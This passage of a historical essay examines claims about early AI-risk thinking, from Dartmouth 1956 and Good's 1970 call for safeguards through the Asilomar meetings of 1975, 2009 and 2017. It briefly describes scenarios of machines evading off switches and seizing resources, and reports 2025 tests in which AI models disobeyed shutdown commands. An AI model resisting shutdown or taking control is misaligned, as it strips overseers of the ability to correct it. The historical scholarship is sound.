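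Simon is harder to excuse. In 1960 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as those that involve rough terrain or dealing with people face to face, and doubts that he was predicting human-level AI. But comparative advantage is about which jobs are most worth giving to machines, and people could keep one even if machines could do every job. Simon's expectation therefore doesn't make his prediction much less bold.

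The earliest survey Muehlhauser found dates from 1972. Of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field, 27 per cent expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent later. By 1972 many researchers had seen how hard the problems were, so opinion in 1956 may have been more hopeful.

None of the forecasts he quotes is from before the workshop, and opinions differed even during it. In notes from that summer, Ray Solomonoff recorded that Julian Bigelow, an engineer, was "not so optimistic" about how good thinking machines could be in a few years. Some of the field's leaders, including Minsky and Simon, were overoptimistic, but not everyone was. Their later predictions are poor evidence of what the four organizers expected from one summer when they applied for money in 1955.

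### The story at seventy

Hertog's anniversary article gets the workshop's length and number of participants (about twenty) right, but its account of what came next is wrong. Hertog writes that when the workshop failed to deliver, people dismissed AI as a pipe dream and research funding dried up. But the years after the workshop were the boom that Muehlhauser describes, and the first major funding cuts came more than a decade later.

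Dartmouth has given two accounts of where the term "artificial intelligence" came from. When Dartmouth (2026) announced a conference for 29 to 31 October, it correctly said that the term came from the workshop proposal. On its page for the conference, *What Must Remain Human?*, it said the term was coined "here in Hanover".

In the announcement, Dartmouth's president, Sian Leah Beilock, said that the question in 1956 was "whether machines could simulate intelligence at all". The organisers had assumed that machines could, and wanted to find out how. Beilock said people must now ask how to ensure AI enhances human judgment without replacing it, and added that "Dartmouth started this conversation in 1956".

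Her claim is fair for a college anniversary if she meant the conversation about AI in general, but if she meant the one about what AI should not replace, it is as unsupported as the claim that nobody at Dartmouth had thought about danger.

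## Checking silence and influence: were the warnings ignored, then inherited?

The Dartmouth papers cover a single summer. According to the usual story, AI researchers took no notice of the danger for decades, until about 2000, when a new generation took up the warnings of Wiener, Turing and Good. But if nobody in the field listened for forty years, it isn't obvious how the warnings reached the people who founded AI safety.

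In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) made a forceful version of the claim that the warnings were ignored. He wrote that AI's pioneers by and large "did not countenance the possibility that their enterprise might involve risk". They gave "no lip service—let alone serious thought" to the safety or ethics of creating artificial minds. He also thought they mostly failed to consider machines becoming cleverer than people, even though they expected machines to match people soon.

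Bostrom hedged everything here except the sentence about lip service. In an endnote he lists some exceptions: Wiener; Good; the computer scientist Ed Fredkin, who talked about his worries in an interview for a 1979 book; and Marvin Minsky, who by 1984 "was also writing about many of the key worries". Minsky was one of the four men who applied for the Dartmouth money, so the endnote contradicts the unhedged sentence. Readers who skip the endnote come away with a stronger claim than Bostrom could defend.

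### How to test a claim of silence

To check whether a group kept quiet about something, a researcher has to decide whose writings to search and which words to search for, and find out how much the group wrote in total.

Who counts as a pioneer can determine the answer. Wiener was a mathematician who didn't write AI programs, and Good was a statistician. If only people who built AI systems count, two of Bostrom's four exceptions disappear and his claim gets stronger. The choice of publications also matters, because a technical paper on a checkers program would hardly discuss the fate of humanity. Silence in technical journals is therefore weak evidence that the pioneers ignored the risks. Lectures, interviews and magazine articles are better places to look.

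People in the 1960s wrote about "thinking machines", "electronic brains" and "automation". Nobody wrote about "AI safety" or "alignment", so a search for those words would find nothing. A search for "artificial intelligence" would also miss a good deal. Burck (1964) noted in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a long *Fortune* article, that many researchers "shudder" at the phrase because it makes people think of imitation humans.

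Wider search terms bring in false matches. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) describes a decade full of worry about machines getting out of control. But one of its main examples, the critic Lewis Mumford, was attacking what he called the "megamachine", a combination of technology and bureaucracy that left no room for human choice. Mumford did mention computers and cybernetics, but he was not predicting that a program would outwit its programmers. Counting him as an early voice on AI risk would be as misleading as excluding Good for writing "ultraintelligent machine" instead of "superintelligence".

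The total amount of writing on AI matters because the field was tiny in its early decades. In a 2020 online discussion of this question, one person guessed that the percentage of AI writing that dealt with risk was about the same in those decades as in 2020, though nobody in the discussion had counted. This person attributed the growth in writing about risk entirely to a roughly thousandfold growth in writing about AI. If that's right, one paper about risk in 1965 would correspond to about a thousand in 2020, with no change in anyone's attitude.

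Without a count, we can refute the claim that "nobody" raised the subject, but we can't properly test the claim that it was "mostly" ignored. Bostrom's endnote and Luke Muehlhauser's timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, can't supply that count. Both men were looking for people who had raised the subject, so an estimate based on their examples would overstate how common such people were.

### The public argument of the 1960s

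AI researchers in the 1960s knew that people thought their work might be dangerous. In 1960, Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, wrote a paper about people's attitudes to intelligent machines, and Arthur Samuel published his reply to Wiener. In 1962, Samuel assured readers of a social science journal that AI was no threat to man, clearly in response to people who thought it was. He also argued there that AI would reduce unemployment rather than add to it.

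By 1961 the subject was familiar enough for comic verse. Hong quotes a poem from that year by Felicia Lamport in which thinking machines misbehave so badly that scientists fear "they'll make mincemeat of Wieners". The joke works only for readers who have heard of Wiener and know roughly what worried him.

*Fortune* published Burck's article on 1 October 1964. He sorted fears about computers into three kinds. The first was mass unemployment, which he dismissed. The second was that computers would become so intelligent that they would push people into "a humiliating and intolerably inferior role". The third was that people would be so charmed by the computer's neat answers that they would stop making important decisions themselves. The *International AI Safety Report* now calls this third fear passive loss of control. Burck pointed out that it would hardly matter if the second fear came true,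 because then the machine's judgment would be better than ours.

He put the second fear to Samuel, whose answer went further than his reply to Wiener. Samuel expected that people would one day write programs that enabled a machine to program other machines, or to design and build a "more powerful machine" than itself. This is the first step of Good's argument, and it appeared in print a year before Good's famous chapter. But Samuel drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that people would have to understand still more than they did then to show a machine how to do this, and so would stay ahead of it.

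Samuel admitted one apparent exception. Somebody might build a machine as complex as the brain, which could act independently of people. He thought this was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

Burck backed this up with an estimate of the cost. He gave the brain 10 billion cells, each connected to 100 others on average, and reported that at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection, an artificial copy would cost more than $1 quintillion. But at those prices the cells would cost $500 million and the trillion connections $10 billion, for a total of $10.5 billion. Burck's figure is about a hundred million times too high. Even with 10,000 connections per cell, the highest number he mentions, the total would be about $1 trillion. The mistake doesn't affect Samuel's main objection, which was that nobody knew how the brain was wired, but the quintillion-dollar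 figure probably impressed readers of *Fortune* more.

Other researchers in the article were much bolder. Minsky predicted that within thirty years computers would be smarter than people in many ways, and thought that intelligent problem-solving machines might well dominate the coming era. Herbert Simon looked forward to computers solving problems too poorly defined for people to solve. Minsky's prediction falls short of superintelligence, but it's hard to reconcile with Bostrom's suggestion that the pioneers had exhausted their imaginations by the time they conceived of human-level machines. Neither Minsky nor Simon seems to have told Burck that this prospect worried him.

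The people who did worry were mostly outside AI or at its edges. The psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had worked on pattern recognition at MIT, thought computers were dangerous because, unlike people, they pursue one goal at a time and have no feelings. He thought this was fine in engineering but not when a government used computers to make moral or military decisions. David Johnson and Arthur Kobler had warned in *Science* that military computers would react too fast for the people nominally in charge. They wanted society to hold back "until we can determine more perfectly what we want from the machines", which is very close to Wiener's advice in the same journal.

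Burck thought they had a point but called their case one-sided, and reported that some computer people found it insulting to computer owners. He was reassured that the warnings existed, because he reasoned that if people had issued them, others were unlikely to overlook them. This doesn't follow, and what happened to Good's proposal six years later is a counterexample.

When U.S. News & World Report interviewed Wiener in 1964, it also put the question to Robert Fano, a computer scientist who ran Project MAC, a large computing project at MIT. Fano said that trying to stop computers was like trying to stop a river from reaching the sea, and that the sensible thing was to build dams and "control the flow". He also compared a computer to a knife, which is dangerous in irresponsible hands but which nobody would ban. Fano took the danger seriously, but he was thinking of people misusing computers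 rather than of a machine with a badly chosen purpose of its own.

So "ignored" is the wrong word for the 1960s, when several leading researchers publicly considered the danger and rejected it, or at least thought that people could manage it. Bostrom's wording is easier to defend than one might expect, because flatly denying a risk in public is neither "countenancing" it nor giving it lip service. But Samuel did give the matter some serious thought, even if he reached a conclusion that Bostrom thinks is wrong.

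### Good's association

In the 1970 paper whose forecast was mentioned earlier, Good made the clearest proposal for doing something about the danger. He wrote that even if an ultraintelligent machine was unlikely to arrive soon, the effects would be so enormous, "good or bad", that it was not too early to consider them. He hoped that people would have "thoroughly discussed" the implications and safeguards by 1980. He said this was his main reason for raising the subject, and that "an association for considering it should be started".

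His discussion of the off switch shows what he thought such an association would face. Once the machine had replaced its operators with robots, it could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. In 1958 Good had thought it enough to give machines the aim of serving human beings. He now concluded that people must keep checking the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians.

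The warning is odd, though. In the same paper, Good considered a world in which people had died out and unconscious machines carried on. He gave this "zombie world" a value of zero, and said it would be preferable to many human societies, whose value was negative because most people in them had lived in misery. Few people who quote him on safeguards mention this.

In autumn 2026, a popular online encyclopedia's article on the risk of human extinction from AI still said that scholars such as Minsky and Good had occasionally worried about a superintelligence seizing control, "but issued no call to action". This is wrong about Good, who called for action in his 1970 paper by proposing an association, with a target date. The mistake probably comes from the article's source on Good, James Barrat's passage about the playful 1998 note in which Good calls people lemmings and asks for nothing. Whoever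 wrote the sentence may never have seen the 1970 paper.

Nobody seems to have answered Good's call, perhaps partly because of where he published it. The paper appeared in the first issue of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*, which few AI researchers are likely to have read. It also covered many other topics, including thirteen generations of computers and a scheme for "press-button peace" through computerised cooperation between countries.

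### From 1966 to 2000

Others discussed the danger during these decades, though no one has shown that they were responding to Good. In 1966 the writer Maxwell Cade argued that a country would have to give its machine full information to get good advice, and would then lose control to it. He added that any country that refused would fall behind one that agreed. The same year, D. F. Jones published *Colossus*, a novel about American and Soviet supercomputers, one of which takes over the world. Hollywood filmed it in 1970.

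Minsky published his 1984 warning in an unusual place for a leading scientist, the afterword to *True Names*, a science fiction story by Vernor Vinge. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook also credits him with a thought experiment in which a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, takes over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. This attribution is secondhand, but if it is correct, a Dartmouth founder had described the modern fear almost exactly, including that the goal itself can be harmless.

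The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that intelligent machines "threaten our existence". He did ask people to act, but in the opposite direction from Good's association. He argued that a virus, an asteroid or the expanding sun would destroy a backward civilisation sooner or later, so people should hurry to build the machines. Good had opened his 1965 chapter with a similar argument. But two of Moravec's examples give no reason to hurry, because the sun will not expand for billions of years and asteroids big enough to matter are rare.

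In 1994, Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, two AI researchers at the University of Washington, took Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human being and asked how to define "harm" precisely enough for a program to avoid it. They subtitled their paper "a call to arms". Their worry was closer to a program destroying its owner's files than to one conquering the world, but this was technical work on safety by people inside the field, six years before such work supposedly began.

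In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. He listed intelligent robots alongside engineered plagues and nanotechnology as threats to human survival, and wanted people to give up the most dangerous research. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute the same year.

Minsky, Moravec, Weld and Etzioni were all AI or robotics researchers, so the usual claim that only novelists and futurists took up the subject before 2000 is false. The milder claim that the field as a whole neglected the danger is probably true. A dozen or so names in forty years isn't many, even for a small field, and most of them wrote about the danger once and went back to other work. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, found that earlier writing on the long-term risks was mostly confined to conference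 papers and edited volumes. An AI researcher could easily have spent a whole career without coming across any of it.

### Did the warnings reach the founders of AI safety?

The best-supported line of influence runs from Good through Vinge. In his 1993 essay, *The coming technological singularity*, Vinge quotes Good's definition of the ultraintelligent machine and cites the chapter, then objects that such a machine would not be humanity's tool. This is very clear evidence of influence, because it shows that Vinge had read Good and was trying to improve on him.

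Yudkowsky in turn opened his first long essay on the subject, in 1996, with a quotation from a collection of Vinge's stories. This proves that he had read Vinge, but because the quotation isn't from the 1993 essay, it is only likely that he learned of Good's argument from Vinge. Bostrom discussed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power in a 1998 paper on how soon superintelligence might arrive.

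Both men were connected with the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for advanced technology whose mailing list started in 1991. Muehlhauser says the list hosted hundreds of discussions, and that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed ideas from it in public. The list would be the obvious place to look for the missing links, but members had agreed to keep the early discussions private. Muehlhauser thought the public archive began in 1998. Wei Dai, who made a copy of it, also found posts from 1996 and 1997, and Muehlhauser replied that he had probably got the year wrong.

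That still leaves the first five years closed, including the months after Vinge's essay appeared. The Extropians must have met the idea before the essay, because one of them was already using the word "Singularitarian" in 1991. They may have got the idea from Vinge's earlier writing. Anyone can search the later posts for Good's and Wiener's names, and even a rough count would be better evidence than most of what people have written about influence.

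For Good's 1970 paper, there is good evidence that the influence did not happen. In 2012, somebody on LessWrong, the forum where Muehlhauser posted his timeline, asked for help getting the paper from behind a paywall. Another member requested it, but a copy turned up through Reddit first. One participant, amused by Good's hope for 1980, wrote "Sorry, Jack", because even in 2012 people had not thoroughly discussed the safeguards. The same person noticed that Good's association resembled the Singularity Institute, which was by then twelve years old.

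If people in that circle had to hunt for the paper in 2012, it is unlikely to have inspired them in 2000. They may have overstated how forgotten it was, though. One of them thought that an article due out that year would be the first to cite Good's paper for its ideas about superintelligence, but nobody in the exchange showed that they had checked this against a citation index. The paper had readers in the 1970s, but they seem to have been more interested in what Good let slip about his secret wartime work with Turing.

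Something similar happened with Wiener in 2013, when a member of the same forum read his 1960 article and was "struck by the strong overlap" with the forum's own discussions. The member set Wiener's passage on the sorcerer's apprentice beside an essay by Yudkowsky on the dangers of making wishes. One reader's surprise doesn't prove that Yudkowsky had never read Wiener. But Muehlhauser had left Wiener out of his timeline the year before, after searching the literature with several assistants, so Wiener can't have been familiar to everyone there.

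Bostrom quoted Wiener's famous sentence in the endnote in 2014, and Russell and his colleagues opened a technical paper with a shortened version in 2016. Freethink and others who are certain that Wiener influenced his successors are therefore partly right about researchers who came to the subject after that. But the evidence is against Wiener having influenced the field's founders, who seem to have found his work later and welcomed its resemblance to their own.

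The table lists the main ideas. Its 1982 entry refers to an article in which Good suggested building an ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve the philosophical problems that stand in the way of an ethical machine.

| Idea | Early author | Evidence of a route to today's field | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine that designs better machines | Good, 1965 | Vinge quoted Good in 1993. Yudkowsky quoted Vinge in 1996. | Lineage, though the last step is only likely |
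| Machines gaining power as people come to depend on them | Butler, 1863 and 1872 | Turing and Wiener both named Butler. | Lineage up to 1960, with no known link after that |
| A purpose that differs from what people want | Wiener, 1960 | A forum member noticed the overlap in 2013. | Precursor, adopted later |
| A machine that gets round its off switch | Good, 1970 | Forum members obtained the paper in 2012. | Precursor |
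| A race between countries that ends in machine rule | Cade and Jones, 1966 | None known | Precursors |
| Leaving ethics for the machine to work out | Good, 1982 | Bostrom says Good "foreshadows" some of his own ideas. | Precursor |

### Does independent discovery make the danger more likely?

If the founders of AI safety worked out for themselves what Wiener and Good had said, their supporters might cite that as evidence for the founders' views. Two groups of clever people, decades apart, would have reached the same worrying conclusion about the same problem.

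But people can reach the same answer separately because they started from the same stories. Wiener illustrated his point with the sorcerer's apprentice and the monkey's paw, and Yudkowsky's essay on wishes is about genies. Yudkowsky didn't need to read Wiener to notice that a wish can go wrong when something powerful grants it literally. Burck also began his article with the sorcerer's apprentice and added Frankenstein's monster. Weld and Etzioni started from Asimov, and Minsky was writing an afterword for Vinge. Good said openly in 1965 that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously".

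Events can also lead several people to the same idea independently. Cade and Jones both described a race for machine supremacy in 1966, when the United States and the Soviet Union were racing to reach the moon and build missiles, so someone was very likely to think of it.

None of this makes the fear false. Wilks compares people who write alarming articles about AI without understanding the technology to H. G. Wells and Jules Verne, who "were often wrong, though sometimes right". The comparison is a good reason not to trust a prediction just because it makes a vivid story, but it doesn't help anyone tell which predictions are right. It also hardly applies to Minsky or Good, who understood the technology of their day very well.

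Sceptics also keep returning to their main argument. The computer scientist Yann LeCun now argues that a superintelligent machine would not want to preserve itself unless somebody programmed it to, which is close to Samuel's reply to Wiener. If we count each return of Wiener's argument as evidence for the danger, we also have to count each return of Samuel's as evidence against it, and the two will roughly cancel out.

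Experiments are more useful than counting how many people hold each view. In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported tests in which AI models, in some circumstances, disobeyed direct commands to avoid being shut down or replaced. The result bears directly on what Samuel and LeCun said, and its relevance doesn't depend on stories about robots, though critics can dispute how realistic the tests were.

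## Checking a precedent: the Asilomar meetings of 1975, 2009 and 2017

In the hopeful part of the usual story, biologists meet at Asilomar, a conference centre in Pacific Grove, California, and deal with a danger they have spotted early. AI researchers later meet there to do the same for AI. But AI researchers met there twice, in 2009 and 2017, and the 2009 group mostly thought fears about AI were overblown.

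| | 1975 | 2009 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Recombinant DNA | Long-term futures of AI | "Beneficial AI" |
| Dates | 24 to 27 February | 21 and 22 February | 6 to 8 January |
| Organiser | Five biologists, for the US National Academy of Sciences | A professional society of AI researchers | The Future of Life Institute, a charity |
| Attendance | 155 | 19 | About 160 |
| Result | Safety rules for laboratories | An interim report | 23 principles |
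| Force | A condition of federal research money from 1976 | None | None |

### From a postponed experiment to federal guidelines

In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and his colleagues made recombinant DNA by joining DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause cancer, to DNA from *E. coli*, a human gut bacterium. The natural next step was to put the combined DNA into live bacteria. Katja Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, recounts that another scientist, Robert Pollack, objected, and that Berg gave up the experiment after talking to colleagues. *A Controversy On Tape*, a 2025 article about mythmaking in this debate, wrongly credits Berg's team with getting the virus's DNA into *E. coli*, the step he decided not to take.

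At a conference in 1973, Herbert Boyer described a much easier way to join DNA from any two organisms. The scientists there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the Academy appointed a committee chaired by Berg. On 26 July 1974, the committee published a letter asking scientists to hold off on some experiments.

Accounts differ on how much the letter asked for. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) describes a moratorium on all recombinant DNA research, while Grace counts three types of experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, a history that quotes the letter, lists two. The letter asked scientists not to give bacteria a kind of resistance that their species lacked, or to join genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. It said only that a third type, joining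 animal DNA to plasmids, should "not be undertaken lightly".

The letter also called for an international meeting. Its organisers, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, gave their own account in the *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*. Of the 155 participants, 83 came from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the press. Attendance was by invitation, mainly for people doing or considering such research and for experts on the hazards. The organisers drafted a statement at the end of the third day. On the last day the participants argued over it section by section and voted by show of hands. The organisers rewrote it afterwards.

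Unlike the committee, Grace mentions that the organisers had hoped to avoid a vote because they didn't expect agreement, but that the participants insisted on one and then overwhelmingly supported the recommendations. James Watson, Joshua Lederberg and Stanley Cohen voted against. (Grace calls Cohen a Nobel laureate, probably confusing him with a biochemist of the same name who shared the 1986 prize.) The writer Henry Bourne, relying on Cohen and Boyer, has suggested that many people were too intimidated to vote as they wished. The organisers taped the debate, so it is possible to check at least its tone. They promised the participants that the tapes were for the archives only, and recommended that nobody copy or distribute them.

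The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues in June 1975, recommended that most of the research go ahead, but with precautions matched to the estimated risk on a scale of four levels. At the lowest level, nobody was to eat, drink or smoke in the laboratory. The next level banned sucking liquids into a pipette by mouth. The third required gloves for infectious material and lower air pressure inside the laboratory than outside, and the fourth required airlocks and a shower on the way out. For riskier work, scientists were also to use weakened bacteria that could hardly multiply outside a laboratory.

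Three kinds of experiment were to wait: those using DNA from highly dangerous germs, those using genes for toxins, and those using more than ten litres of a culture that could make something harmful. The organisers admitted that they were guessing at the risks, and wrote that "this ignorance" made caution wise.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American biomedical research, issued guidelines in June 1976 that drew heavily on the Asilomar discussions. Scientists had to follow the guidelines to get NIH money. The NIH relaxed them as evidence came in, and by 2015 they placed few limits on the research.

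### How early was early?

Grace wrote her study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Eliezer Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. MIRI wanted to know whether the "basic story" about Asilomar was true and what it might teach people who worry about AI. Grace read primary and secondary sources and interviewed four people: Berg and David Baltimore, who had organised the meeting; George Church, a geneticist who had not been there; and Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who helped her decide what to ask. She did not interview a critic of the meeting, but she made good use of a critical history by the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky. MIRI warned that nobody had independently vetted her conclusions.

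She chose six features that make AI safety work look unlikely to succeed and asked whether the biologists of 1975 had faced the same difficulties.

| Difficulty | Did it apply in 1975? |
|---|---|
| The danger is unlike earlier ones | Partly. The organisms would be new, but the problem of handling dangerous germs was not. |
| Few respected scientists are worried | No. Leading molecular biologists raised the alarm, though others disagreed. |
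| The risk is hard to reason about | Yes. Scientists on both sides relied on intuition and speculation. |
| The remedy is useless if the danger isn't real | Mostly, but better laboratory safety was worth having anyway. |
| People can't safely learn from failure | Yes. Nobody can easily recall an escaped germ. |
| Work has to begin 15 years or more in advance | No. |

The last row matters most for the claim that scientists acted early. In 1975, scientists were worried about experiments they could already do and had put on hold. Baltimore told Grace that the participants had spent little time on dangers more than five years away because they had enough to do with the present ones. He also knew of nobody who had predicted the new methods. The published statement mentions that "serious problems may arise" later from large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture, and it proposes annual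 meetings to reassess the risks. But it contains no plan for those later problems.

Other histories date the first worries slightly earlier. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes a 1971 summer school in Sicily where Berg lectured on his virus work and about eighty people stayed up until midnight discussing the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* traces a public argument about a "biological revolution" to the 1960s. So biologists were not the first to worry about genetic engineering, though much of the earlier argument was about redesigning human beings rather than about bacteria escaping from a lab.

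The biologists therefore acted early in the sense that they paused before anyone was known to have come to harm, which is unusual and to their credit. But they were not preparing for a technology still decades away, which is what Good asked people to do in 1970.

### Was there a danger to deal with?

Scientists now widely agree that recombinant DNA research is fairly safe, and Grace judges that the dangers that prompted the conference were "close to non-existent". The claim that the meeting averted a disaster is therefore almost certainly false.

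Caution can be reasonable even if no accident follows, just as insuring a house is reasonable even if it never burns down. The scientists who urged caution did not have to think an accident was likely. People still disagree about whether they should have been less worried. Scientists at the time did not know one reassuring fact, that DNA often moves between different organisms in nature. Grace found no strong argument for safety that people should have seen in advance, and tentatively sides with the majority who thought the concern worth acting on.

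It is harder to say whether the rules would have worked against a real danger. Grace imagines organisms that escape about once a month, and precautions that halve the rate. If the organisms cause a brief stomach ache, the precautions prevent half the stomach aches. If the first escape would destroy civilisation, they delay that by about a month. Laboratory precautions are therefore much better protection against accidents that people can survive and learn from. The weakened strain of *E. coli* also turned out to be hardier than its designers believed.

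It is also unclear whether the biologists would have closed down their own field if the risks had looked worse. They had made sacrifices to keep to a pause and had put a few experiments off limits. But several of them, including Berg, noticed that people tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were not. Pollack, who had first complained to Berg, said he would probably have rationalised away his concerns if his own work had been at stake. A significant minority at the meeting thought nobody should ever constrain science.

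The meeting's real achievements were smaller. The pause seems to have held everywhere, without any law to enforce it. Laboratory safety improved while researchers with no training in handling germs were rushing into the field. The rules could also loosen as people learned more, which many safety rules never do. But Baltimore thinks worry about engineered germs probably distracted people from natural ones, which he still considers more promising as weapons.

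So the claim that scientists saw a danger early and dealt with it is accurate but incomplete. They stopped work they suspected was dangerous and found a reasonable way to resume it, but the danger turned out to be very small.

### Who set the agenda

Critics of the meeting object more to how a small group reached its conclusions than to the conclusions themselves. Krimsky complained that the participants concentrated on the hazards of experiments they wanted to do themselves and ignored commercial uses and misuses. The organisers had deliberately excluded human genetic engineering and biological weapons, which both worried outsiders, although one working group called for a treaty against military use. Stilgoe similarly argues in *Summit and new UKRI programme can drive a democratic approach to regulation* that the people who would have to obey the rules had set the agenda. Science for the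 People, a left-wing group of scientists, said much the same at the time in an open letter to the participants demanding a say for the public.

Self-interest was also obvious. Many participants hoped that regulating themselves would keep the government from doing it. On the last evening, law professor Roger Dworkin explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research hurt somebody. His talk frightened the audience and, by several accounts, helped persuade them to agree on rules the next day. When one working group disagreed with the recommendations, the organisers refused to print its view at length. Krimsky suspects they feared that visible disagreement would invite outsiders to take over.

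The scientists agreed to the rules partly because they could see what might happen if they didn't, so their restraint was not unprompted. This doesn't prove that the rules were bad, since people often take precautions because they are afraid of lawsuits.

Berg and Baltimore defend the narrow agenda, arguing that the meeting succeeded because it kept to scientific questions, which scientists could hope to settle. A similar attempt for stem cell research failed because the disagreement was not about science. Berg also argues that inviting so many journalists kept the meeting from looking like a secret gathering that handed down orders, and that the scientists' openness won them public trust.

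This explains well how 155 people managed to agree in four days. It answers Krimsky less well, because he wanted other people to help decide which questions mattered. Having a reporter in the room informs the public but doesn't involve it in those decisions.

### The rules that Boston wrote

If the meeting was meant to head off regulation, it worked at the federal level, where Congress passed no law on recombinant DNA, but much less so around Boston. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) traces what happened there, using city records and the papers of early biotechnology companies.

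In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA work at the second-highest level of containment. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, learned of it from a newspaper story and held public hearings. He had long picked fights with the university, but he reasonably asked why anyone would do such work in one of the most crowded cities in the country. That summer, soon after the NIH guidelines came out, the city halted all recombinant DNA research for three months.

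The city then appointed a review board that included clerical workers, physicians, neighbourhood leaders and Krimsky. In January 1977 the board recommended letting the research go ahead under rules stricter than the NIH's. The city agreed, and banned work needing the highest level of containment. Baltimore, who worked at MIT and had helped run the Asilomar meeting, wrote that "we need to be cloning now" and complained to the provost that the city's rules barred research he wanted to do that the NIH's allowed.

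People expected biotechnology companies to stay away, and some in California did choose towns where they hoped for less interference. But when Biogen looked for an American laboratory in 1980, it picked Cambridge, partly because the argument there was over and nobody knew what the neighbouring towns would do. The city had accidentally repealed its rules in 1978, and Biogen helped revive them. Another company, the Genetics Institute, tried Somerville, which had no rules. About 200 residents came to discuss the plan, and one alderman asked how people in Somerville were supposed to feel if the subject had frightened scientists five years earlier. The company opened in Boston instead and moved to Cambridge in 1982.

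That June a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. The company said the bacteria were harmless, but its president still took water samples from sewer drains and answered questions from city officials. By 2024 ninety communities in the area had their own rules. Banks and landlords had come to like the rules, and asked to see a company's local approval before lending or leasing to it.

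Scheffler has strong evidence that the companies wanted rules that wouldn't suddenly change, but it explains less well why the industry grew so large around Boston. Biogen also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and the towns wanted jobs and tax revenue. Vellucci privately told the head of the Genetics Institute that he wanted the company in Cambridge but would "roast" him at the public hearing. Scheffler accepts that other regions probably took a different path.

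Even so, the history qualifies one of Grace's findings. She reports that companies followed the NIH guidelines voluntarily, apparently because of social pressure, and mentions Cambridge as an exception. But around Boston, now home to the densest cluster of biotechnology research in the world, many companies had to follow city or town rules. People who cite Asilomar as proof that scientists can govern themselves leave out this local regulation.

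### The sceptical panel of 2009

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) set up a panel of 25 established researchers on the long-term future of AI, chaired by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's page about the panel lists 19 people who met at Asilomar in February 2009, after months of discussion by email and telephone. The page also mentions Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's essays on the singularity among the ideas to consider, which is direct evidence that Good's argument had reached mainstream AI research by 2008.

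Horvitz and Selman's interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), describes "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" among mainstream AI researchers, who were also skeptical about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The group that dealt with these questions suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and focusing on more practical problems.

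The report's next sentence begins with "Nevertheless" and describes the panel's shared sense that more research on understanding and verifying what complex systems might do would be valuable. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that people could study its likelihood and risks.

The panel therefore endorsed some research that AI safety workers also wanted, but not the fear of superintelligence. Quoting only the endorsement can make the panel sound like an ally, but quoting only its scepticism is just as misleading, because the panel thought the question deserved more work. When the Future of Life Institute listed the organisers of its 2017 meeting, it introduced both Horvitz and Selman as chairs of this panel. That described their experience fairly, but a reader who didn't look up the report could easily assume that the panel had been worried.

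The report is also limited as evidence. The chairs summarised other people's opinions without saying how many held each one, and they said that a final report was still to come. A book on the singularity reprinted the text as Horvitz and Selman (2012), *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*, so the interim report was still the version in use three years later.

Horvitz and Selman were unusually careful about the comparison with 1975. They chose Asilomar mainly because it was "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". They liked the symbolism of scientists taking responsibility and hoped to write something as crisp as the biologists' statement, but said "the symbolism stops there". The biologists had faced a sudden breakthrough in the middle of a moratorium, while AI researchers openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

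That reason for calm has aged badly, but the panel judged one nearer-term risk much better. Its members thought that criminals or hostile governments might one day use AI to make more capable malware, and that researchers should start on defences before anyone tried it.

### How the 23 principles were written

The Future of Life Institute held its 2017 meeting as a sequel to a 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico. The programme, *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), lists sessions on jobs, human-level AI, superintelligence and law, and a two-day workshop beforehand for the institute's grant recipients. The sponsors included Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

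The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the principles were drafted. The organisers began by collecting opinions from existing reports on AI and condensing them into a list. They surveyed the invitees and revised the list before the meeting. At Asilomar, small groups improved some principles, added new ones and in several cases produced rival versions of the same principle. Finally, the organisers surveyed the participants on each version and kept 23 principles that at least 90 per cent of them supported.

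This process was more open than that of many committees. But the 90 per cent threshold applied to each principle separately, so it doesn't mean that 90 per cent of the participants supported the whole list. Every participant could have rejected two of the 23 principles, and all 23 would still have passed if the rejections were spread evenly.

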